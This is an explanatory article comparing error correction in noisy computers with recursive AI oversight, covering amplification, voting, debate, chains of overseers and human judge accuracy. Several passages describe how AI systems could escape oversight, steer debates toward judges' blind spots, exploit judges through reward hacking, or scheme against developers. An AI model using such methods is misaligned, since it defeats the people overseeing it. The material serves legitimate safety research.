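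Error correction keeps producing heat in every cell, and the automaton relies on that heat being removed. Gács concludes that nobody could build a three-dimensional automaton of unlimited size, because each cell would need its own escape route for the heat. A cube with 100 cells along each edge has about 17 cells for every cell-sized square of its surface, and a cube with 1,000 along each edge has about 167. A row or a flat grid can be any size because heat can escape sideways or upwards from every cell. The quantum automaton also relies on its surroundings, through built-in connections that continually carry disorder away.

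Gács removed the need for a prepared start for remembering a small amount of information and for computations with a very short input. A longer input still has to enter the row in encoded form. In the main version of his theorem, the encoding also depends on how long the computation will run. Gács sketches a way to avoid this dependence by having the automaton move the computation to higher levels as time passes.

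No one has yet removed the quantum automaton's need for a prepared initial state. Dünnweber and colleagues explain that without one, the hierarchy would have to grow more slowly than existing blocks correct their errors, because faster growth would spread too many new errors. Douglas and Mghirbi's ring needs a perfect encoder to prepare the qubit and the levels of the clock.

**Encoding and readout.** The 2001 version of Gács's automaton still needs an observer to encode longer inputs, but it no longer needs the error-free decoding that the 1986 theorem assumes. The observer only has to look at the right cell after enough time has passed. Unless a fault interferes, looking too early shows a blank rather than a wrong answer. But a single cell is no more reliable than its last update, so an observer who wants a more reliable answer still has to compare several cells, and this comparison happens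 outside the automaton. Schemes for qubits still need decoding. Dünnweber and colleagues recover the output by decoding the highest level of the hierarchy, and Douglas and Mghirbi assume a noiseless decoder with access to the whole ring.

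## How would errors build up or shrink in recursive oversight?

In Gács's automaton, each level of the hierarchy repairs most of the damage that gets past the level below, so the error rate falls from level to level. Recursive oversight also works in levels, but its basic operation, amplification, makes errors more likely. Errors can shrink over many rounds only if another operation lowers the error rate by more than amplification raises it. Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016 and called the second operation reliability amplification. He modelled it on redundancy in computing, but he argued informally and did not prove a threshold theorem.

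### Why amplification multiplies failures

Suppose a person splits the review of a large program among ten AI assistants, and each assistant has a 1% chance of behaving badly, for instance by reporting a dangerous module as safe. If one false report makes the verdict wrong, the review fails about 10% of the time. Distillation then trains a new assistant to imitate the whole review, including its failures. When ten of these new assistants share a larger task, the failure rate rises to about 63%. A lower starting rate only delays the problem. If each of the first assistants fails one time in a million, the failure rate still reaches 63% after six rounds.

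To measure reliability, Christiano treats an AI system as a random draw from a distribution over policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how an agent responds to every possible input. A benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people it serves. The system is ε-close to a benign policy if its distribution is within total variation distance ε of some distribution over benign policies alone. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In effect, the draw produces a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, an adversary that can do anything, like a fault in Gács's proofs.

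Reliability amplification takes several copies of such a system and combines them into one of similar ability with a much smaller ε.

### Three agents and a vote

For a single decision, Christiano's procedure has four steps:

1. The system draws three agents independently.
2. The agents talk for a while, and each proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

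If all three agents are benign, the chosen action is benign too. The probability that two or more are adversaries is about 3ε², and Christiano accepts failure in that case. The difficult case is one adversary and two benign agents, which has a probability of about 3ε. A random choice among the three proposals would pick the adversary's a third of the time, so the failure rate would stay at ε. The procedure therefore helps only if benign agents can recognise each other, or recognise good proposals, better than chance. For example, if the adversary's proposal wins only 5% of the time in this case, the failure rate falls to about 0.15ε + 3ε². Repeating the procedure could reduce it further.

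Voting is harder to use on longer tasks. Suppose three agents each propose a first step in designing a program, and each step belongs to a different plan. Once the vote has chosen one step, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue, so the other two cannot take over if that agent fails later. Christiano's answer is that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for pairs of agents to share a plan, as long as the third could settle later disputes between them.

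### How agents differ from gates

Correct copies of a gate all compute the same value, but a question put to an AI system may have many good answers. Christiano gives the example of a system that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and the bad answer is as common as any particular good one. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one, there may be no way to tell the bad answer apart, and the error rate can never fall below 1%.

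Gates also have equal influence on a vote, whereas a highly capable adversary could dominate a discussion. Suppose each of three agents has a probability ε of being a malicious superintelligence instead of a friendly human. Two humans probably could not control a discussion with such an adversary. Even if they never accept its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals will fail in a way they do not foresee. The probability that at least one of the three agents is an adversary is about 3ε, compared with ε for a single agent, so the procedure could do worse than a single agent.

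Voting among gates requires several times as many gates but leaves each gate's task unchanged. Agents with a fixed time limit, however, have to use part of it to argue and criticise proposals, which leaves less time to think about the decision itself. Christiano was unsure whether more agents or more rounds could make up for this.

### Gaining ability and reliability together

Reliability amplification therefore costs some ability, and ordinary amplification costs some reliability. Christiano asks when alternating between them improves both.

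In the best case, two benign agents can always reach the correct agreement, and the failure rate falls from ε to about ε². Ordinary amplification raises the failure rate only by a constant factor. Suppose it takes three rounds of amplification to gain more ability than one vote loses, and each round multiplies the failure rate by ten. The failure rate rises to 1,000ε, and the vote then reduces it to 3(1,000ε)². Both ability and reliability therefore increase if ε starts below one in three million, which is a strict requirement.

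Christiano thought it more likely that benign agents would recognise good proposals imperfectly, in which case the vote reduces failures only by some factor R. Let Δ be the ability this costs. Let R′ be the factor by which ordinary amplification multiplies failures, and Δ′ the ability it gains. The two operations together can then improve both ability and reliability if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10 and adds Δ′ of ability, while each vote divides the failure rate by 4 and removes Δ of ability. Five votes divide the failure rate by 1,024, which slightly more than offsets the 1,000-fold increase from three rounds of amplification. The combination gains ability if 3Δ′ is greater than 5Δ, so each vote must remove less than 60% of the ability that a round of amplification adds. Christiano considered the condition plausible but by no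 means certain, and he did not measure any of the four quantities. He also noted that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure limits how low the failure rate can go.

### A toy model with an error floor

A simple calculation can illustrate these lower bounds, though it does not model any real system. Each round, ten calls to the current assistant produce one answer, and one bad call spoils it, so a failure rate of ε per call becomes about 10ε per answer. Three independent answers then go to a perfect majority vote, which leaves a failure rate of about 3(10ε)² = 300ε². Errors shrink if 300ε² is less than ε, which happens when ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33%.

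The human's decisions and the training of the next assistant can also go wrong, and the vote does not check them. If they add an error δ in each round, the new failure rate is

300ε² + δ.

The following table shows what happens when ε starts at 0.1%, well below 1/300.

| Round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.01% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.040% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.0027% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 0.011% | 0.17% |
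| 5 | practically 0 | 0.0103% | 0.20% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.0103% | 0.46% |
| 12 | practically 0 | 0.0103% | 1.7% |

With δ = 0.0001, the failure rate settles near 0.000103, almost exactly at the error floor, δ. Extra votes among the assistants could remove the remaining 0.000003 but not δ itself. δ thus corresponds to the trusted part of a fault-tolerance scheme, like the single voter in the three-copy example, whose own error rate limited the result.

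The failure rate has a stable level only if ε = 300ε² + δ has a solution, which requires δ to be at most 1/1200, or about 0.083%. In the last column δ is slightly higher, so the failure rate rises slowly for ten rounds and then quickly. A developer who measured only the first five rounds could think the rate was stable.

The result also depends on when the vote happens. If three assistants vote on each of the ten sub-answers before the person combines them, the failure rate becomes 10 × 3ε² = 30ε². This still takes 30 calls, but errors now shrink for any ε below 1/30, and the limit on δ rises to 1/120. Christiano's trial implementation also places the vote before the combining step.

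All of this assumes that the three copies fail independently. If one in ten failures has a cause that all three share, the vote leaves a tenth of the failures that amplification creates. Amplification multiplies failures by ten, so the vote at most cancels that increase, and the error rate never falls, however small ε was at the start.

### Voting on a million small steps

Voting on small steps has worked on a suitable task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would on average make its first mistake after about 100 moves.

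Their system, called MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to a single alternative, and the correct answer, which has probability p per vote, wins with probability

pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At p = 99%, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million per move, so a million moves have almost a 99% chance of having no errors. At p = 90%, the same task needs a lead of eight votes to have about a 98% chance. MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models.

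It also discards answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format, before counting the votes. Meyerson and colleagues found that a formatting mistake can indicate that the reasoning went wrong too. The system discards these answers mainly to reduce errors that several calls share.

MAKER avoids most of the difficulties on Christiano's list. Votes count as equal only if they match exactly, which works because the puzzle has a clear right move at each step. The models do not exchange arguments, so none of them can dominate. The experiment's trusted parts are the division of the task, which people had already worked out, and the ordinary software that passes the position from one call to the next and counts the votes. In a review of an unfamiliar program, choosing how to divide the task may be the hardest step, and nobody can check that choice by looking for answers that match exactly.

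Separate checkers can replace a vote when answers do not match exactly. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that independent checkers multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and each checker is five times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. After three checkers accept an answer, the odds that it is correct are 9 × 5³ = 1,125 to 1. The number of checkers needed grows only logarithmically as the target error rate shrinks. But the checkers' verdicts must be independent given whether the answer is correct. If all three checkers have the same blind spots, the second and third add nothing, and the odds stay at 45 to 1.

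*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) derives a near-zero error floor for many-layered networks and treats MAKER as a practical example with a similar structure. In its model, messages between agents can be missing but not wrong, because each agent can soundly certify the claims it passes on. The model does not cover general debate between language models, where messages can be persuasive but false.

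### Arguments that mislead every copy

Voting makes errors more likely when most copies are wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three votes is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes only about 2% of the time. *Odds Law* states that if independent voters are each right less than half the time, the probability that their majority is wrong approaches 1 as their number grows. This can happen on some questions even when the average failure rate is low. An assistant with a 1% failure rate might fail on every attempt at 1% of the questions, which voting cannot correct. Voting could correct the failures if they instead fell on a random 1% of the assistant's attempts at every question.

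Christiano treats the second case as a separate problem, security amplification. He gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a copy of himself to sabotage a joint project. Showing the same argument to ten copies does not help, because it misleads all ten. He defines an attack as any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. Security amplification means combining agents into a group so that attacks on the group are much harder to find than attacks on any member. Ideally, each round would multiply the difficulty until nobody could find an attack in practice.

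He proposes dividing every question into pieces too simple to mislead anyone. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each copy of the agent sees only a single word or a summary of what the words mean, no copy needs to read the phrase. An attacker would then have to cause some copy to produce it. Similarly, separate copies could check each step of a misleading argument without seeing its conclusion.

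To say what counts as simple, Christiano imagines a random process that generates questions. Half the time it uses various direct methods, and the other half it generates a larger question and picks one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it. If the process produces a question Q with probability μ(Q), the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits.

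A sub-question is simpler than the original if many questions could have led to it. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Suppose 100 questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits and 16 sub-questions, all lead to the same sub-question. The random process then produces that sub-question at least 100/32 times as often as any one of those questions, so its complexity is at most about 38.4 bits. With only ten such questions, the ratio would be 10/32, so the argument would not guarantee a reduction.

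The plan works only if the questions that cannot be divided further are simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano suggested testing this directly. He estimated that ten people, each viewing a new random question every 30 seconds, could together get through about two million in a year, and that some deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times faster. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits in his measure) contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

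He was also sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one, and the plan has other gaps. Some skills are lost when a task is divided. For example, copies who never see a whole French sentence will translate it badly. Copies that each behave well can also cause harm that none of them intended, as might happen if one works out what a user wants and another works out which action best achieves it. Christiano later wrote that his specific method of dividing questions could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible. Even if it did work, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human, and not those that training introduces, which the toy model represents as δ.

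### Where errors enter during training

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, shows where such errors can arise. A human, H, divides questions into sub-questions and combines the answers. Asking H every time would take too much of H's time, so a model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions. The main model, X, answers the sub-questions and learns from the combined answers it produces with H′. Errors can come from H's decisions, from how H′ imitates them, or from how X learns from the combined answers. H′ has to keep learning because H's decisions depend on X's answers, which change during training.

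Training can filter out an overseer's random errors. If an overseer makes random mistakes in 1% of its ratings, a model cannot predict which ratings are wrong, so its best strategy is still to give the answers that the overseer usually rates highly. Christiano noted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, therefore already contains a form of reliability amplification. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, an overseer that fails 1% of the time changes the average reward by at most 0.01, which is too little to make a very bad action attractive.

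Richard Möhn set out to test whether overseer failures grow or shrink in such a system. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he modified the code from the 2018 experiments so that the overseer sometimes failed. The trained model became more reliable than its overseer, which he found encouraging. But he wrote that such a small experiment gives few insights, and that his other results either confirmed what he already understood or were useless because of mistakes. The experiment used supervised learning, where a model imitates given answers. He had planned to repeat it with reinforcement learning, but left alignment research in 2020.

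### Chains of overseers

In nested scalable oversight, a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. In a larger study, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examine how likely a whole chain of overseers is to succeed. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They measure skill with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins ten games out of eleven.

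"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates the chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates are 51.7% for a debate in front of a judge, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in programs and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the way that steps combine in the calculation does not depend on particular models.

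Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the Guards' chances of winning each step. Smaller steps are easier for the Guards to win, but there are more of them. The following table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to two examples. In both, Guards and Houdinis improve equally fast with general ability, and the Guard has an advantage when the two are equally able.

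| Number of steps | Advantage of 200 points, total gap of 500 | Advantage of 600 points, total gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | 16% | 56% |
| 6 | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 58% |

With the larger advantage, six steps raise the chance of success from 9% to 62%. With the smaller one, a second step helps only slightly. If Houdinis have the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

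Beyond some number of steps, adding more always reduces the chance of success, because each step carries some chance that the Guard loses, even to a Houdini of its own level. This is the main difference from a threshold theorem, since a chain of overseers has no redundancy unless something within each step corrects errors, such as several Guards that fail independently.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and used a formula to calculate the results for chains. They assumed that each step is independent and that a Guard that has passed the previous step is fully trustworthy. They note that in practice one step may affect the next, which could compound or reduce errors.

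### Chains of teachers

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained real models in a chain. A weak model labeled examples, and a stronger model learned from those labels and then labeled examples for the next model. Students can learn a teacher's mistakes from its labels, so the researchers trained them only on labels that a filter marked as reliable. The gains built up from one student to the next, and as the students got larger, the chain gave better results than having the weakest model teach each student directly.

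The filter is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate whether the teacher's answer is correct. On tests of general knowledge, the teacher answered about 53% of the questions correctly, but 98% of the labels that passed the filter were right. On a set of harder mathematics problems, only 69% of the labels that passed were right.

The filter had learned to recognise correct answers by training on a separate set of questions with known answers. These answers came from outside the chain, much as fresh ancillas come from outside a quantum computer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter still worked on new questions of the same type but got worse when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A chain that moves on to new kinds of tasks would therefore probably need new known answers from outside along the way.

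Checking answers is also easier than checking whether a new model is safe to use as the next overseer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents do this safety research and estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The paper argues that such estimates could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. If the next generation will do the same research for its successor, one wrong estimate can put an unreliable system in charge of the next estimate.

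## Can human judgement serve as the fresh, reliable input?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chain of teachers depended on known answers from outside the chain. People are the obvious source of such answers in recursive oversight. Human judgement would then serve the same role as fresh ancillas in a noisy computer. The table compares the two on the five properties that make an ancilla useful.

| Property | Fresh ancilla | Human judgement |
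|---|---|---|
| Known state | The designer knows what state it should start in | Often nobody knows the right answer in advance |
| Independence | Its errors have nothing to do with errors already in the machine | Judges often see the AI's answer or arguments first, and many people share the same biases |
| Renewal | New ancillas keep arriving during the computation | People can keep judging new questions, but they bring their old beliefs with them |
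| Disposal | The machine discards or resets it after use | A developer can replace a judge but cannot reset one |
| Rate | Enough arrive at every step | Careful judgements are slow and expensive |

### Judging without an answer key

The biggest difference is that an ancilla's correct starting state is known in advance. It should be 0 whatever the machine is computing, so an engineer can test the supply by measuring a sample and counting every 1 as an error. When a person judges a new program to be safe, there is often no known answer to check the verdict against, because people seek such judgements when they don't already know the answer.

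A human judge also has to supply the standard of correctness, whereas with an ancilla the error-correcting code defines what counts as an error. A judge can therefore be well rested, careful and free of any influence from the AI, and still be wrong.

Developers can test judges on questions with known answers, but such questions take a lot of expert work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to hard problems, along with expert notes on their errors. The experts marked 382 of 396 items in a set of science questions as reliable enough to use, but only 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 items on Lojban, an artificial language. Even a perfect test set would measure a judge's error rate only on questions that experts can already answer, but recursive oversight is meant for harder ones.

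### A bound on human error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), asks what a debate could still achieve if people are sometimes wrong and nobody knows on which questions. In his model, a human oracle H answers questions, and its answer to the same question may vary. Debate avoids running all of a much larger computation M, typically a tree of questions in which people answer the simplest ones, at the leaves. That would take far too many human answers, so the debaters follow one branch down to the point they disagree about.

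This is safe only if M would give a safe answer when run in full and the debate leads to the same answer. In comments elsewhere, Irving points out that systematic human bias can make M itself unsafe, even without debate. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because M can repeat its queries. But if people always get a certain question wrong, M has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

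Irving therefore assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. If μ covers a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, people may be wrong about any 10,000 of them.

In his debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob alone can choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human is asked one of these questions, Bob can replace the answer with whatever he likes.

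Suppose Alice's statement is false, and she can win only because people are wrong about certain questions. Those questions fit within Bob's allowance, so he can correct the answers. But his ability to change answers also makes true statements harder to defend. If Alice's case rests on one human answer, Bob can overwrite it. If it rests on the majority among 50,000 different questions, 30,000 correct answers remain even after Bob falsifies 10,000 and people get another 10,000 wrong. When both sides play their best, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that withstands errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

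This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could use only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. Irving's intuition was that a meaningful result would survive this restriction, but he was not confident.

### Which questions reach the judge

The bound means little until someone specifies μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters put to them. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, mostly ones involving very small probabilities. If the debaters learn to steer eight debates out of ten towards such questions, people could be wrong in up to 80% of debates, even though they are still wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions.

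Measuring errors against the debaters' own questions closes this gap. Developers can see these questions by running the trained debaters. But they still have to assume that people rarely answer them incorrectly, and further training could change the questions again.

Noise in a computer is easier to bound than human error. Gács's proofs assume a limit on the probability of a fault at every place and time, so a computation cannot push its fault rate above that limit by sending data to a particular place. Human error has no such uniform limit, and debaters can gain by looking for cases where people often err.

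The same assumption appears in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to show before using an AI system for research inside the company. One key assumption is that "(simulated) human inputs" reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant questions. Simulated inputs weaken the comparison with ancillas. If a model trained to predict human verdicts answers in place of people, its verdicts are not fresh, because they carry whatever errors it learned in training.

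### Resetting a copied debater

Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests representing it by a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in four steps:

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob's internal state at that moment. This is Cliff, who decides for any question whether Bob may overwrite the answer. After each decision, the system resets Cliff to the snapshot.
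3. The system draws sample questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many. If ε is 1%, he should reject about 100 or fewer out of 10,000.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Because of the resets, Cliff cannot remember earlier questions or change his policy as the debate develops, so the sample in step 3 tests the same policy that applies in step 4. Irving notes a weakness in this scheme, which is that Cliff must have worked out a great deal in advance, and that could be very hard.

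Resetting an ancilla returns it to a state known to be correct, but resetting Cliff returns him to whatever state Bob was in at the snapshot. This removes only what Cliff might have picked up since then. If training has given Bob a blind spot, every copy has it too, and resetting won't remove it.

Human judges cannot be reset even to this extent. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that experiments with human debaters cannot fully reproduce such snapshots of a mental state. The closest substitute is a new judge who has not seen the case, which removes the influence of earlier arguments but leaves the biases most people share.

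### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody can verify ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known answers. He also questioned how many true statements would survive Bob's overwriting. He offered an analogy, though he was unsure how far it applied, in which the human is replaced with a perfect oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one particular program, the relevant answers concern only a tiny fraction of all programs. Bob can overwrite every one of those answers, so Alice loses unless she can prove her claim unaided. In the example with a million questions, a claim that depends on only a few hundred would fail in the same way, since Bob can overwrite 10,000.

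On measurement, Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, which developers can compare with the usual ones. For example, if a team of experts spends days on each of 1,000 questions drawn from the distribution μ and disagrees with the usual judge on 30, the judge's error rate is about 3%, not counting mistakes that the experts share. This requires knowing μ, which Irving considers hard.

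Irving's other suggestion is that developers raise ε until the debates stop making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing". It would measure how much human error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not how much error there is, and a threshold theorem's guarantee depends on both.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and those mistakes are often close to random, whereas manipulation pushes mistakes in a chosen direction.

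### How accurate are human judges?

Recent experiments give some idea of how often people err when judging subjects they know little about. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for five experiments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development, such as nuclear fusion or images of black holes. In the debate condition, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

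| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges, but a single adviser did not, and even the best method left about a third of the answers wrong. If judges were right 57.6% of the time on every question and erred independently, a majority vote would need about 230 of them to bring the error rate down to 1%. A real vote would probably do worse, because many people get the same questions wrong. Selecting confident answers had a limited benefit. Judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time and made up little more than a quarter of the total.

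These figures are not estimates of ε for oversight in general. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics and balanced true and false prior beliefs, which keeps accuracy low. But the questions were simple matters of fact and the debates lasted only three short turns per side, whereas a real review might involve a long argument with a single hidden flaw. Irving thinks oversight experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect this problem.

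The five commercial AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one. People were much less accurate than the models on these questions, so the case for human judges has to rest on their independence, since a person's mistakes need not be the same as a model's.

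### Mistakes that pass from the AI to the judge

That independence is fragile. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they estimated which answer was right, saw the answer of a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up.

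The model was right 75% of the time. The participants' final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so their research did no better than accepting every answer from the model. When the model was wrong, research on average still made them more confident in its answer, though by less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions for questions the model got wrong were likely to point a non-expert towards the truth.

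These judges resembled ancillas reused without a reset. A judge who accepts the AI's answer whenever a question is too hard adds no independent information on that question, so the AI's mistakes go uncorrected. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the same habit partly explains an influential 2022 result, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. People can achieve this by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest, even if they cannot spot any errors in its answers. This benefit will shrink as models improve, because people will know less that the models do not.

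The study tested an older model and simple forms of assistance, and its instructions ruled out using other AI systems for the research. Raters who consult a language model could be even less independent, especially if it is related to the model under review and misses the same errors. Adding AI advisers with opposing views may not fix this. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, some participants discussed the debate with two language models, one assigned to each side. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57% during the discussion, but the gain was not statistically significant.

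An AI system can also influence a judge simply by being persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with ordinary online participants. On questions of British policy, AI shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral chat, while elite competitive debaters shifted them by about 8. No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI.

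The advantage seemed to come from the amount of information. An AI limited to human message lengths and writing speeds made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was then no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

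These conversations concerned opinions and had no opponent to expose false claims, so they do not show how often a judge in a debate would go wrong. They do suggest that oversight protocols should limit how much the AI can write, as Carro and colleagues did with a maximum of 100 words per turn. Time may also act as a reset, at least over months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a judge who returned to work the next day would probably still be under much of the AI's influence.

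### When training finds the judge's errors

When a model learns from a judge's verdicts, training rewards bad answers that the judge systematically mistakes for good ones. These answers may be rare at first, but they become more common, so the judge's effective error rate rises even though the judge has not changed. This can happen without the model intending to persuade the judge. Gates differ because their fault rate does not depend on whether a fault would benefit the computation.

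*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with an AI judge. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. Because the final answers were checkable, they could see when the judge's verdict was wrong. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. When a second model criticised each answer, the judge remained accurate throughout training, though the critic could also learn to mislead the judge unless the researchers constrained it.

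The experiment involved no human raters, so it does not show how quickly people would become easier to mislead. But the mechanism requires only that the judge makes systematic errors that the model can find, and people often make systematic errors. A steady flow of new verdicts would therefore not be enough for renewal, because training can keep exploiting a weakness if each new judge shares it.

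### How many judgements are enough?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes human labels as "expensive and often offline", meaning that people often provide them before training instead of during it. Such labels resemble a stock of ancillas prepared at the start. Unlike ancillas, the labels do not decay, but the model changes and may later give kinds of answers that no person has judged.

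The time needed to collect fresh labels depends on how carefully people must make them. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, about 5,100 answers required some 1,700 hours of research. At that pace, 100,000 judgements would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person. Faster judgements would probably be less accurate, and UK AISI lists how to balance time per judgement against the number of judgements as an open question. It also warns that reviewers find it hard to stay attentive when almost everything they see is fine. Adding routine reviews could therefore reduce the quality of each one.

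Nobody has derived a minimum rate of human judgements for oversight, as has been done for fresh qubits in a noisy memory. Debate reduces the number of judgements needed, but a single judgement can then decide the case. Unless the protocol protects against human error, the result is no more reliable than that judgement.

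## What happens to a training loop with no outside information?

Careful human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to train models on data generated by other models. If they do this repeatedly without adding outside information, each new model can learn about the world only what the earlier models' data contains. The theorem about noisy reversible circuits does not cover this loop, but a simpler result from information theory does.

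### The data-processing inequality

Suppose people label some examples, a model learns from the labels, and a second model learns only from the first model's outputs. This forms a chain:

truth → human labels → model 1 → model 2

Each stage depends on the truth only through the stage before it. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. By the data-processing inequality, no stage of such a chain can have more mutual information with the truth than the stage before it.

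For example, suppose the truth is a yes or a no, both equally likely, and people label it wrongly 10% of the time. The label then carries 0.53 bits of information about the truth. If model 1 repeats the label but makes its own random mistakes 10% of the time, its answer carries 0.32 bits. If model 2 repeats model 1's answer with the same rate of random mistakes, 0.20 bits remain. No other way of processing model 1's answer could give model 2 more than 0.32 bits.

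Training can still filter out the labellers' random mistakes, because the inequality compares the model with the whole set of labels, not with a single label. But if all the labels share a mistake, nothing later in the chain can reveal it. The inequality no longer applies once information about the truth reaches a later stage by another route, such as new labels, an experiment or a complaint from a user.

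### A worked example

Suppose each model estimates the average height of a population. Heights have a standard deviation σ of 10 cm. Model 1 averages n = 100 real measurements, so its error has a variance of σ²/n, or 1 cm², and is typically about 1 cm.

Model 2 sees no real measurements. It averages 100 heights that model 1 generated, which vary around model 1's estimate with the same σ. Model 2 therefore inherits model 1's error and adds a new, independent one of the same typical size. Variances of independent errors add up, so after k generations the error variance is

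kσ²/n.

The estimate of model k is only as good as an average of n/k real measurements. After 100 generations, that is one person.

Now let a share α of each generation's data be new real measurements. Only the rest comes from the previous model, so the new estimate inherits a fraction 1 − α of the old error. If the old error variance was V, the new one is

(1 − α)²V + σ²/n,

which levels off at

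(σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − α)²).

For α = 10%, this is about 5.3σ²/n, which means a typical error of 2.3 cm.

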